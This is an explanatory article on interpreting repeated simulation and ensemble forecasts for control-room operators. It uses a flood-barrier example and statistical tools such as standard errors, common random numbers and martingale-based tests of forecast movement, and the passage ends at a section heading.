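# Showing uncertain simulation results to operators: telling a simulation artefact from a real change

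## What changes when a simulation is run again

A computer simulation calculates how a system such as an estuary, a power grid or a hospital may develop, starting from measurements of its present state. Operators use simulations to look hours or days ahead, and they repeat the calculation as new measurements come in. Some use a digital twin, a simulation continuously updated with data from one particular site. A new forecast rarely matches the previous one exactly, so operators have to judge whether the real system has changed, the measurements have improved, or the difference is a simulation artefact with no bearing on their work.

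### Runs, ensembles and updates

A *run* is one execution of a simulation. It gives one possible course of events, such as a tide that peaks at 3.1 metres at ten past eight. Many simulations use random numbers to represent events that nobody can predict exactly, such as gusts of wind. The computer generates these numbers by a fixed recipe that starts from another number, the *random seed*. Running the program again with the same seed and inputs gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences on some machines. With a new seed, the gusts change and the tide peaks a little higher or lower. Specialists call runs repeated with new seeds *replications*. Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, holds that replication, with one variant, can deal with most problems of analysing a simulation's output.

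An *ensemble* is a set of runs read together as a range of possible outcomes. The runs may differ in their random numbers, their starting conditions or the model itself. Weather centres vary the starting conditions because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official report on a storm flood, explains how the Dutch water authority, Rijkswaterstaat, uses the 50 such runs issued by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to derive 50 forecasts of the sea level on the Dutch coast. *Spread* is how much the runs of one ensemble differ, usually given as a standard deviation.

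An *update* is a new run or ensemble for the same future moment, usually with newer data. *Lead time* is the time between making a forecast and the moment it concerns. A forecast made at noon for a high tide at eight in the evening has a lead time of eight hours, and the one o'clock update has seven. How much a forecast changes between updates varies widely from storm to storm. Before the North Sea surge of December 2013, a Thames forecaster saw the first hints on a Monday morning, and the forecast then changed very little during the first half of the week. The tide came within a couple of centimetres of it, according to the Environment Agency's *The calm after the storms* (2014). Ten years later, storm Pia was much harder for Dutch forecasters to predict. The spread was exceptionally large, the scenarios changed quickly, and the forecast went from several raised tides to one.

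Operators are the people who watch such forecasts and must respond to them, and their jobs vary. *Workshop on Quantification, Communication, and Interpretation of Uncertainty* (Whitaker, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes a pipeline from the simulation through analysts to decision makers and the public. In hurricane forecasting, meteorologists compare an ensemble, settle on a track, and publish it with its uncertainty as a cone on a map, which officials use to plan. The Thames Barrier in London divides the work in a similar way. Forecasters there work twelve-hour shifts around the clock and supply the information, but the Duty Controller decides whether to close the barrier, as the Environment Agency's *Keeping London safe from flooding* (2015) sets out. The decision doesn't depend on a single trigger level. The Environment Agency's *The Thames Barrier* describes a matrix that combines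 tide, surge and river flow, with forecasts up to 36 hours ahead and new data every minute. At the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, a computer system orders and carries out the closure, and a human team steps in only if the system fails or seems about to make a wrong decision.

### The range of outcomes and the error in that range

Whitaker and colleagues write that data on a computer screen tend to look more precise and certain than they are. This is partly because a single figure can have two quite different uncertainties.

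*The MORE Plot*, a 2008 conference paper by Nelson, distinguishes risk, the range of things that may happen, from error, the uncertainty in the simulation's estimate of that range. Nelson's example is a company that wants to know how many barrels of a chemical it will need next year. A first batch of simulated years gives an average of 273,000 barrels, with nine years in ten falling between 199,000 and 378,000. Because the batch is small, the ends of that range are uncertain, and Nelson draws a small interval around each to show by how much. Simulating many more years shrinks those intervals, but the range stays about as wide as before.

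When a display shows a probability, it is easy to confuse the range of possible outcomes with the error in the estimate. Suppose that 12% of the runs end in a flood. This means that about one in eight of the simulated futures is a flood, but the 12% is also an estimate from a finite number of random runs, and another batch with new seeds would give a slightly different share. Statisticians call this variation *sampling noise*, or Monte Carlo error, and a short calculation gives its size. An operator who forgets it will treat every movement of the figure as a real change, while one who confuses it with the uncertainty of the weather may dismiss a well-founded rise.

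With few runs, estimates of rare outcomes such as floods, blackouts and collisions are the least reliable. Nelson notes that ten runs may be enough for a tolerable estimate of an average, but are too few to estimate the 5th percentile.

Neither uncertainty covers the possibility that the simulation misrepresents the real system, which Nelson calls model risk. *Simulation Output* (Nelson and Pei, 2021) also stresses uncertainty about the inputs that drive a simulation. On 12 November 2019, the water in Venice rose to 189 centimetres above the local datum, the second-highest level on record. *The prediction of floods in Venice* (Umgiesser, Bajo and colleagues, 2021) reports that every operational forecasting system badly underestimated it. Much of the shortfall came from a small cyclone over the northern Adriatic, where an error of 10 to 20 kilometres in the cyclone's track is enough to spoil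 the forecast for the city. More runs with the cyclone in the wrong place would have reduced the sampling noise without correcting the forecast.

### Causes of a difference between two displays

Six things can make a forecast on a screen differ from the one before it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Example | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers | The data stay the same, but a new seed sends 29 runs over the limit where 24 went over before | Simulation artefact |
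| Faulty sensor | Weed clogs a tide gauge, which then reads 30 cm too high | Simulation artefact |
| Changed model or setting | Technicians install a new version of the sea model overnight | Simulation artefact |
| Threshold or rounding in the display | The share rises from 12% to 13%, and a screen that rounds to the nearest five jumps from 10% to 15% | Simulation artefact |
| Valid new observations | A buoy shows that the storm lies 20 km south of where the simulation had put it | Information update |
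| Alteration in the world | A pump fails, or the storm turns | Real change |

A *simulation artefact* comes from the simulation, faulty input or the display, and does not reflect new knowledge of the situation. An *information update* occurs when valid new data improve the estimate, though the situation may not have changed. A *real change* is a change in the situation itself.

New sensor readings can improve a forecast or make it worse. The tide office in Venice corrects its model with recent readings from the local gauge, which allows a new forecast every hour. If the gauge broke, its faulty readings would enter the forecast in the same way as good ones. At the Thames Barrier, where gauge levels arrive every 60 seconds, staff investigate a fault immediately and, if necessary, send someone to the instrument.

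A new model version may be better than the old one, in which case the operator should believe the new figure. But the step from the old figure to the new one is not evidence of a change in the storm, and an operator who reads it as "the storm is getting worse" is mistaken. Such steps are fairly common. *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model*, a 2025 study of the Maeslant barrier by Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues, used sixteen years of forecasts. The weather model went through several updates in that period, and by the time the study was published, newer versions had replaced both the weather model and the sea model.

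When a decision depends on a threshold, a small change in a simulation's result can reverse it. The system that Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues studied advises staff whether maintenance at the barrier is safe. It compares the probability of high water with a critical value of 1%, so a change from 0.9% to 1.1% switches the advice from safe to unsafe. During storm Pia, the official forecast for Rotterdam was 3.00 metres, exactly the closing level. A forecast of 2.95 metres would have described practically the same storm but been below that level.

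A display can also stay unchanged because an update failed to arrive. When this happens at the Maeslant barrier, the previous forecast stays available, and the system shows the date and time of the last update so that users can notice the failure.

Some changes between simulation runs reflect new information about the future and are neither real changes nor computer artefacts. Storm Pia formed near Iceland on 20 December 2023, but the ensembles of 17 December already contained raised tides on the Dutch coast, and the scenarios shifted repeatedly in between. Those shifts could not show the storm changing course, because it did not exist yet. They were not all artefacts either, since each new ensemble started from newer measurements of the atmosphere. Much of the movement came from forecasters learning more about a future that had not itself changed, so an operator could not have correctly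 labelled it either "real" or "computer".

An information update deserves the same weight as a real change when operators decide whether to close a barrier, because either one changes the best estimate of the coming water level. The distinction matters much more for other decisions. If a forecast rises because a pump has failed, somebody needs to repair the pump, but a rise caused by a more accurate buoy reading requires no repair. An hourly update normally brings new random numbers and new observations at once, and perhaps a failing gauge as well, so a rise of five percentage points may be partly random variation and partly new information.

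### Five percentage points at a flood barrier

In an invented example, a control room crew looks after a barrier across an estuary with a port behind it. At its ordinary height the barrier holds back normal tides, and ships pass through a lock. For a higher tide, the crew can close the barrier fully by raising steel flaps along the top and shutting the lock for the night. Every hour the crew runs a simulation of the next high tide, due at 20:00, 200 times. A display shows the share of runs in which water overtops the barrier at its ordinary height. The share is 12% at 11:00 and 17% at 12:00. Full closure takes four hours, so the operator must decide by 16:00.

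At 11:00, 24 runs went over the crest, and at 12:00, 34 did. This rise could come from a very small change in water level. If ten runs peaked one centimetre below the crest at 11:00 and one centimetre above it at 12:00, the display would show the same increase. The Maeslant maintenance system avoids such jumps by treating each run's water level as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of at least 10 centimetres. It calculates the probability that the true level is above the limit and averages this over all the runs. A run one centimetre under the limit then counts as about 0.46 of an overtopping, and a run one centimetre over it as about 0.54. With this method, the same ten runs would raise the share by less than half a percentage point.

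An operator who closes a barrier because of a rise that the simulation produced by itself has responded to a *false alarm*, and the port pays for most of it. When the Maeslant barrier closed for Storm Pia, shipping stopped at about 18:30 and the waterway reopened towards 05:00. Every closure also adds inspection and maintenance. If the operator instead dismisses a real increase in danger as noise, the streets behind the barrier flood. The two mistakes harm different people. Umgiesser and colleagues describe how, in Venice, the port fears forecasts that are too high, while shopkeepers fear forecasts that are too low. An error of ten centimetres can matter, because the city's barriers stay open with a forecast of 105 centimetres, and an actual level of 115 could flood the city.

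Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed events, and vice versa. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues replayed 5,802 daily forecasts through the maintenance system. With the critical probability set at 1%, the system gave 1,626 false alarms, nearly two thirds of its warnings, and missed one case of high water. At 10% it gave 667 false alarms and missed 36 cases, and at 50% it gave 121 false alarms and missed 287. These figures concern the safety of maintenance crews, for whom a false alarm means a lost working day. They should not be applied to closure decisions, where both mistakes have far more serious consequences.

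Whether the five-point rise matters also depends on costs. If a needless closure costs €150,000 and an overtopping costs €1 million, closing pays whenever the probability of overtopping exceeds 15%, provided that closure prevents the whole loss and that the displayed percentages are *calibrated*, meaning that events given 17% happen about 17% of the time. The displayed probability has crossed that threshold, so the decision depends on whether the rise is real. If an overtopping cost €10 million, the threshold would be 1.5%. At eleven o'clock the operator should then already have been preparing to close, and the cause of the rise would make no difference.

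What happens that evening won't clearly show whether the operator chose well either. If the true probability of the water reaching the crest is 17%, it will stay below the crest 83 times in 100, so a sensible closure will usually look needless afterwards. Closing the gates also changes what the gauges record. During Storm Pia, the water at Rotterdam reached only 2.44 metres instead of the forecast 3.00, because the forecast assumed the gates would be open but they had closed. On the seaward side, at Hook of Holland, the forecast of 3.10 metres was off by three centimetres.

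The operator's third choice at noon is to wait. Updates will arrive at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, with one more at 16:00 if it is on time. Waiting until then does little harm and may show whether the 17% holds. After 16:00 the crew can no longer finish in time, so waiting longer means leaving the barrier as it is.

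## Calculating how much a forecast should move

Anyone with a pocket calculator can work out how much of the barrier crew's rise from 12% to 17% could be sampling noise, using only those two figures and the number of runs behind them. Statisticians can also calculate how far a forecast should move, on average, as it takes in new measurements. That calculation needs a log of past forecasts, so it is better left to the staff who maintain the simulation, when they have time.

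### The noise in a share of runs

Suppose the water would go over the crest in a share p of an endless number of runs. The share in a batch of N independent runs is an estimate of p. Across many such batches, the estimates scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), called the *standard error*.

With 200 runs and a share of 12%, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or 2.3 percentage points. At 17% it is 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 3.5 points. The five-point rise is 1.4 standard errors, which statisticians write as z = 1.4. If only the random numbers changed, a difference at least this large, up or down, would appear in about 16 of 100 comparisons. By the usual convention, a difference is *significant* when z is about 2 or more, which chance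 alone produces in 5 of 100 comparisons. This rise falls short of that, so the crew cannot rule out sampling noise.

With 2,000 runs in each update, the error of the difference falls to 1.1 points, and the same five-point rise has a z of 4.5. Chance alone would produce a rise that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs cut it only to about a third. About 400 runs per update would have given the rise a z of 2.

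A significant difference rules out only sampling noise. If weed clogs the tide gauge and the faulty readings push the forecast up, a batch of 2,000 runs will still show a significant rise. Large batches also make trivial differences significant. With 20,000 runs per update, a rise from 12% to 13% has a z of about 3, though no crew would act on it.

A z of 1.4 does not rule out a real change either. The 200-run figures are compatible with anything from a fall of two points to a rise of twelve. Even if the true share had risen by five points, a comparison of two 200-run batches would reach significance only about three times in ten. The crew's decision may depend on how it interprets the rise. In the example, closing is worthwhile above a probability of 15%. If the crew treats the whole rise as noise, its best estimate pools the two batches, giving 58 overtoppings in 400 runs, or 14.5%, which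 is below the limit. If it attributes the rise to better data, its best estimate is 17%, which is above the limit. A significance test cannot determine which estimate to use. If the computer is fast enough, a simpler remedy is to add 1,800 runs with the noon data, which would estimate the noon figure to within about a point and take only computing time.

Guessing by eye how much a forecast should move is a poor substitute for calculating it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment that people read too much into weak evidence and too little into strong evidence. Less experienced participants made larger errors. A single noisy update is weak evidence, so operators may read too much into it.

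### When no run reaches the limit

The formula breaks down when the count is zero. If none of 50 runs overtops the barrier, the estimated share and its standard error are both zero, which would wrongly imply that the barrier is certain to hold. If the true chance of overtopping is 2%, a batch of 50 runs contains no overtopping 36% of the time, and if it is 5%, 8% of the time. The largest true chance that would still produce no overtopping in one batch out of twenty is 5.8%. The rule of thumb 3/N gives nearly the same answer, 6%.

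If an overtopping is serious enough to justify closing whenever its chance exceeds 1.5%, the crew can't tell from 50 runs without an overtopping whether the chance is above that limit. It would take about 200 runs without one to make a chance above 1.5% implausible. The displayed percentage may also change from batch to batch while the true chance stays the same. With a constant true chance of 2%, about a third of 50-run batches show 0% and about a quarter show 4% or more.

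Runs that stay dry still help estimate the chance of flooding, because a batch whose highest tide stops 60 centimetres below the crest suggests a lower chance than one with a dozen near misses. *Estimating the Probability of Events that Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) similarly uses forecasting models to estimate the chance that a single vote decides an American presidential election. For a barrier, an analyst can fit a curve to all the simulated peaks. If the peaks average 40 centimetres below the crest with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, a bell curve puts 2.3% of them above it. That figure depends on the shape of the curve above the crest, where there are no runs to check it.

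### Using the same random numbers twice

Much of the noise in a comparison comes from giving each update its own random numbers. Staff can reduce this noise by using the same random numbers for both updates, so that run 57 at noon has the same simulated gusts as run 57 at eleven. This method is called *common random numbers*. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. If each quantity has variance σ² and the paired runs have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ).

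Suppose simulated peaks have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, each update uses 200 runs, and the average peak rises by 2 centimetres. With fresh random numbers, the standard error of the difference is 2 centimetres, so z is 1. With common random numbers and ρ = 0.9, the variance of the difference falls to a tenth, the standard error falls to 0.63 centimetres, and z rises to 3.2. The crew would need 2,000 independent runs per update to get the same standard error.

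Pairing also changes how to interpret the share of runs that overtop. The rise from 24 runs to 34 could mean that ten runs crossed the crest and none dropped back, or that 22 crossed it and 12 dropped back. If runs were equally likely to move either way, all ten would move in the same direction about once in 512 comparisons, while a split of 22 to 12 would not be unusual.

Using common random numbers, such as the same 200 seeds all day, would make the display much steadier, because unchanged inputs would give exactly the same share every hour. But each share would be no closer to the truth. If those 200 seeds happened to contain too many strong gusts, every forecast that day would be too high by a similar amount, and the crew could not tell from the steady display. The method is useful for comparing forecasts, but estimating the share itself accurately still takes many runs.

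A shared seed alone often fails to keep the runs matched. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows why with a small epidemic model. The program works through people in order, taking each random number it needs from a single list. If person 1 catches the disease, the program uses a second number to set the incubation time, so person 2's infection depends on the third. If person 1 is vaccinated, the infection and the extra draw both disappear. Person 2 then gets the second number, which can change whether they fall ill for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. The numbers used for every later event shift too. The correlation between paired runs can even turn negative, in which case the shared seed makes the comparison noisier than independent runs would. Adding one ambulance at ten o'clock to a simulated emergency department could cause the same problem.

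The solution is to tie each random number to an event instead of to its place in the list, so that "person 2, infection, day 4" always gets the same number. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, built such a scheme and compared it with the ordinary method, which also reused its seeds. Based on 500 runs per scenario of an HIV prevention model, the scheme needed 24 times fewer runs to estimate infections averted over five years with the same precision, 2.3 times fewer over 20 years, and 1.4 times fewer over 50 years. The gain shrinks as the programme's effects spread to nearly everyone in the simulated population, and it is largest for small interventions, where noise does the most harm. Under the ordinary method, many of the paired runs showed the prevention programme causing extra infections,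 and Klein and colleagues attribute this to random number noise.

Pairing runs becomes less useful in chaotic models, however carefully the runs are matched. As small differences grow in a weather simulation, the correlation between paired runs falls towards zero, and the variance of their difference returns to 2σ². Even the initial difference may be spurious. Ancell (2017), in *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, reports that changing one input of a widely used weather model sets off numerical noise, which travels across the map much faster than any physical disturbance could. The noise is probably harmless in dry weather, but it can grow quickly in thunderstorms and heavy rain, and Ancell warns that researchers may mistake the result for a physical effect of their change.

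### Changing one input at a time

When a difference is too large for sampling noise, the staff can look for its cause by rerunning the simulation with one thing changed at a time. In an invented example, technicians install a new version of the sea model between 11:00 and 12:00, and new gauge and weather data arrive in the same hour. The staff run all four combinations of old or new model with old or new data, 2,000 times each, using the same set of seeds for each combination.

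| Data | Sea model | Share of runs over the crest |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Old version | 12.4% |
| 12:00 | Old version | 13.1% |
| 11:00 | New version | 16.2% |
| 12:00 | New version | 17.0% |

The new data add less than one percentage point under either version, while the new version adds almost four with either set of data, so most of the rise is an artefact of the upgrade. Running another batch with the noon data, the new version and fresh seeds checks the noise. A result of 16.4% would be well within the variation expected by chance.

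Here the two effects add up, but they don't always. If a new version uses gauge readings that the old one ignored, for example, the effect of the data depends on the version. Running every combination shows this, but each additional input doubles the work, so three inputs with two states each need eight batches. A small estuary model can finish these within the hour. For a weather model that fills a supercomputer, the staff may have to choose one or two swaps, or do the work after the storm. Because any swap in a chaotic model changes the results everywhere, they should compare whole ensembles rather than single runs.

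Buffalo and colleagues describe a placebo test for the software. The modeller adds a vaccine with no effect, so the program makes extra random draws but nobody gains protection. If the outcome differs from the run without the vaccine, the program is assigning random numbers to the wrong events. An identical outcome doesn't prove that the program is sound. At the barrier, technicians could install the new version with its new feature switched off and see whether the forecast moves.

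Swapping inputs shows what moved the forecast, but not whether the change was justified. If the whole rise comes from one tide gauge, somebody still has to compare it with a neighbouring gauge to learn whether the sea has risen or the instrument is faulty.

### Testing every hour

A crew that compares each update with the previous one makes 24 comparisons a day. When nothing has changed, each comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false signal. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of a day without false signals would be 0.95 to the power of 24, or 29%, so the crew would get at least one on 71% of uneventful days. Neighbouring comparisons share an update and are not quite independent, which makes the true figure slightly lower than 71%. In a control room with ten such displays, the crew makes 240 comparisons a day and can expect about twelve false signals.

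To keep the chance of any false signal in a day at 5%, the textbook correction tests each of the 24 comparisons at about the 0.2% level, which requires a z of about 3.1. With 200 runs per update, the share would then have to jump from 12% to more than 23% in a single hour to trigger a signal, and the test would miss a true rise of five points about 19 times in 20. With 2,000 runs per update, the same test would catch such a rise nine times in ten. Only more runs can reduce both false signals and missed changes at once. The fraction of signals that are false also depends on how often real changes occur.

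Comparing each update only with the last one can also miss a slow trend. A share that climbs by one point an hour for ten hours never makes a significant step, but the crew would see the ten-point rise at once by comparing the latest figure with the morning's.

### Small shifts behind large percentages

A probability is calculated from another quantity, such as a water level, the load on a cable or a count of votes, and it can change a lot while that quantity barely moves. This is well documented in election forecasts. *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (Gelman, 2024) uses a forecast for the American presidential election in which Kamala Harris had an even chance of winning with a predicted 51.6% of the two-party vote. At 52%, her chance would be about 60%. A ten-point change in win probability therefore corresponds to a change of 0.4 points in the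 vote, which is too small for any poll, or any average of polls, to detect. An earlier post on Gelman's blog, *Is it meaningful to talk about a probability of 65.7%* (2012), explains the relationship using simulation runs. A one-point rise in win probability means ten more wins in 1,000 simulated elections, and a national swing of about 0.04 points of the vote is enough to produce them.

How much the displayed percentage changes when the forecast shifts depends partly on the spread of the simulated tides. If the tides follow a bell curve, the share above the crest depends only on how many standard deviations separate the crest from the middle of the forecast. A share of 12% puts the crest 1.17 standard deviations above the middle, and a share of 17% puts it 0.95 above. With a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the rise from 12% to 17% on the crew's screen therefore corresponds to a forecast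 4.4 centimetres higher. The same 4.4 centimetres would raise a share of 50% by almost nine points. With a standard deviation of only 5 centimetres, it would raise a share of 12% to 38%. The spread usually shrinks as the tide approaches, so if the forecast is still near the crest, the same shift tends to change the percentage more as the deadline nears.

The share can also rise when the expected level has not changed. If the spread widens from 20 to about 25 centimetres around the same middle value, 12% becomes 17%, because more of the curve lies above the crest. A crew that sees only the percentage cannot tell whether the forecast tide has risen or become less certain.

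Magnification also makes forecasts look more decided than they are. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), from the same blog, considers a candidate forecast to win 52% of the vote, with a standard error of two points. Newspapers used to report that as a statistical dead heat, but it gives the candidate an 84% probability of winning. Gelman thinks people were better off with vote shares in many ways, though he still sees value in the probabilities. For the barrier, the equivalent is to read the forecast level in centimetres, which better shows how much has changed, beside the percentage, which matters for the decision.

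### How far learning should move a probability

Gelman's example also shows that a forecast should move only in proportion to what new information adds. Eight new polls of Pennsylvania put Harris ahead by a point on average, while the previous day's forecast had Donald Trump ahead by a point. Taking the polls at face value would have raised Harris's vote share by one point and her win probability by 25 points. The forecast moved far less because the model combined the new polls with all the information it already contained.

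If a forecast uses all the available information properly and stands at 50% today, the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must also be 50%. If that average were 60%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 60% today. The forecast may well change tomorrow, but its expected change is zero. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a *martingale*.

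Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, used this property to test how much a series of probabilities moves. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes from one forecast to the next, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and is zero when the outcome is certain. On average, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty. To see why, suppose a forecast goes from p to q. The squared change minus the reduction in uncertainty is (q − p)² − p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), which simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The average of q is p, so the average of this expression is zero.

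Augenblick and Rabin work through a small example, forecasting the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four cases are equally likely. Their average movement is 3/16, although no single case has that movement. The initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75, is also 3/16.

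For a forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, the expected movement is 0.25, however quickly the information arrives. Suppose a forecast goes up or down by ten percentage points at each update, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step adds 0.01 (0.1 squared). The shortest route, five steps in the same direction, has a movement of only 0.05, but most routes are longer. The average is 25 steps, which gives 0.25. A forecast that jumps straight from 50% to 100% in one update also has a movement of 0.25.

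The same rule applies to real changes and better measurements. A good forecast already accounts for the chance that a pump will fail or a storm will turn, and it moves when that happens. The movement test therefore cannot separate real changes from information updates, but it can detect movement without a corresponding gain in certainty, which sampling noise produces.

With 50 runs and a share near one half, the sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5/50, or 0.005. Each change between updates includes the sampling error of both, so noise adds about 0.01 to the movement per update. Over 24 hourly updates, the total is 0.24 if the share stays near one half, nearly as much as all the movement that learning should produce between 50% and certainty. With 200 runs, noise would add 0.06 over the day, and with 2,000 runs, 0.006. Augenblick and Rabin found that moderate measurement errors hardly matter. In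 their simulated example, movement rose by about 2% when 95% of readings fell within a window ten points wide. With 50 runs and a share near one half, the equivalent window is about 28 points wide.

A similar rule applies to forecasts of levels. The expected squared movement of the average forecast equals the expected reduction in its variance. Suppose the spread (standard deviation) of the tide forecast shrinks from 20 centimetres in the morning to 12 in the afternoon. The variance falls from 400 to 144, a reduction of 256, so the average forecast should typically have moved by about 16 centimetres. If it regularly moves by twice that, either the ensembles are too narrow or something other than new information is moving the forecast. If it regularly moves by only two or three centimetres, the morning's ensembles were probably too wide. This check requires a log of the spread as well as the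 level, because any sequence of levels could come from a sound forecast of something very uncertain.

### Judging a series and not a jump

Both results concern averages, so a single jump can hardly violate them. A sound forecast that starts at 5% will reach 100% one time in twenty, perhaps in one jump, and it could easily move from 12% to 17%. Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement a single complete series can have before it can be rejected at the 95% level. For a series that starts at 50%, a simple argument gives a limit of 5, twenty times the expected value. Better proofs lower the limit to about 2.1, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.3. Even reaching 1.3 would take more than 30 swings of 20 points. They also prove that no single series can be rejected for moving too little.

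In practice, the analyst pools many series to run the test. For each update in the log, the analyst squares the change and subtracts the reduction in uncertainty, then checks whether the average result differs from zero by more than its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Forecasts that start near 50% average 0.25 each, so reaching 3 takes about a dozen high tides, and more if most forecasts started at 12%.

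Augenblick and Rabin tried the test on three kinds of forecast. In a panel of more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the probabilities moved 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. An algorithm's estimates of the chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little. Prices on a large betting exchange moved by about the right amount, once rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise were removed. None of these forecasts came from a control room, but the baseball result shows that even a well-designed program can move its forecasts too much or too little without anyone noticing from the individual forecasts.

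Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, study the quantity on the barrier crew's screen, the proportion of a forecast distribution on one side of a threshold. They also find that its total volatility should add up to an amount fixed by the initial forecast. When a model's forecasts move too much, they use a filter to correct the published probabilities without changing the model. They prove that the filter also reduces the average squared error. They applied it to simulated data and to forecasts of professional basketball games.

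A simulation can pass the movement test and still produce poor forecasts. Forecasts that ignore a whole class of measurements pass because they behave like sound forecasts made without those measurements. Forecasts from a consistent but wrong model of the estuary may pass too, until the analyst adds the actual outcomes to the series. The test also cannot detect errors when the forecast is exactly 50%, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero there.

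### Why steady drift can be sound

A forecast that creeps in one direction, such as 18%, 17%, 15%, 13%, can still be rational. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) shows that only the average change has to be zero, so the usual change can be in a predictable direction. Operators often distrust such a forecast because they think that if they can see where it is going, the simulation should have gone there already.

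Suppose that a pump has a 2% chance of failing in each of the ten hours before high tide. The chance that it fails before the tide is 18.3%. If it is still running an hour later, the chance is 16.6%, and after five hours it is 9.6%. The forecast predictably falls at almost every update, but each hour there is a 2% chance that the pump fails and the forecast jumps to 100%. The small fall, weighted by 98%, and the large jump, weighted by 2%, cancel exactly. Lowering the forecast to 5% at the start, in anticipation of these falls, would be overconfident.

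Lewis argues that the pattern applies well beyond deadlines. Someone who gives the French president a 60% chance of re-election expects the next piece of news to be favourable more often than not. Favourable news might raise the figure to 63%, and unfavourable news, being more of a surprise, might lower it to 54%. If favourable news is twice as likely, the average stays at 60%. A well-calibrated barrier forecast of 12% ends at zero 88 times in 100, so on most evenings it will have fallen.

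Drift can also be a fault, when a simulation takes in new data too slowly. One evening's record cannot show whether drift is a fault, because a forecast that responds too slowly and a sound one can follow the same path. Lewis looks instead at calibration over many forecasts. If tides given a 12% chance of flooding the streets after a long decline do so 12% of the time, the decline was justified. Small revisions are not a bad sign in themselves. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts of geopolitical questions and found that the most accurate people revised often and by small amounts. The least skilled made large, infrequent revisions or kept confirming their first judgement.

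### Revisions that predict one another

With a log of many tides, the staff can test directly whether their forecasts respond too slowly to new information. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) starts from the idea that a good forecast already contains the information in all earlier forecasts of the same event, so its revisions should be uncorrelated with past revisions. Earlier work had mostly examined a forecaster's predictions of different events, such as the next year's growth, made year after year. In a 1985 working paper, Nordhaus argued for following successive forecasts of one event, which in some circumstances gives a more powerful test. Of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 showed a positive correlation. An upward revision tended to be followed by another, so the forecasters had either responded too slowly to new information or deliberately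 smoothed their figures.

This doesn't conflict with Lewis's point. In the pump example, nine small falls in a row look strongly related, but a log of several hundred tides would also contain the jumps to 100%, and over the whole log a fall would not predict another fall. Nordhaus's test needs enough events for the rare large revisions to appear. With too few events, a sound forecast of rare failures will seem to respond too slowly to new information.

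For simulations, the sign of the correlation between successive revisions helps to identify the cause. Sampling noise makes it negative. If the noon batch happens to come out too high, the forecast rises too much at noon and the next revision tends to be downward. The correlation is −0.5 when the revisions are only fresh noise, zero when they reflect only new information, and in between for a mixture. A positive correlation suggests that the simulation absorbs its data too slowly. A negative correlation can also mean that the simulation overreacts to each new measurement and the next update corrects it. Staff can tell this from noise by increasing the number of runs, which reduces noise but not overreaction.

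With 24 revisions, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.2, so one day's log is barely enough to detect pure noise and will miss a moderate mixture of noise and real change. A few hundred revisions are a more sensible minimum, and they should come from different storms, since the hours of one storm have much in common.

Forecasts can have faults that don't show up in their revisions, even when the revisions are uncorrelated. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, note that Nordhaus's property can be assessed but not formally tested without further assumptions, and they propose a test that uses the entire forecast distribution. The analyst draws one value at random from the 12:00 forecast and finds its rank within the 11:00 forecast, as a number between 0 and 1. The analyst repeats this for each later pair of consecutive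 forecasts, then ranks the actual tide within the last forecast. If the forecasts are sound, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to one another.

One of their examples has a forecaster who gets the central value right at every step but believes that each remaining step is twice as variable as it really is. The revisions of the central value are uncorrelated, so Nordhaus's test detects no fault. But the ranks bunch around the middle, because the later forecasts fall too close to the centre of the earlier ones. At the barrier, a simulation with this fault would show the crew a steady and sensible tide level but overstate the chance of overtopping whenever that level was below the crest.

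## What archives of weather forecasts show about jumps between runs

Weather centres rerun their global simulations every six to twelve hours and keep the results. For any past date, an archive holds the forecasts made from two weeks to a few hours ahead, along with the weather that followed. Researchers have used these archives to test two rules of thumb: that a forecast which keeps changing is less reliable than a steady one, and that a trend across several forecasts will continue. They have found little evidence for either.

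### Measuring jumps, trends and flip-flops

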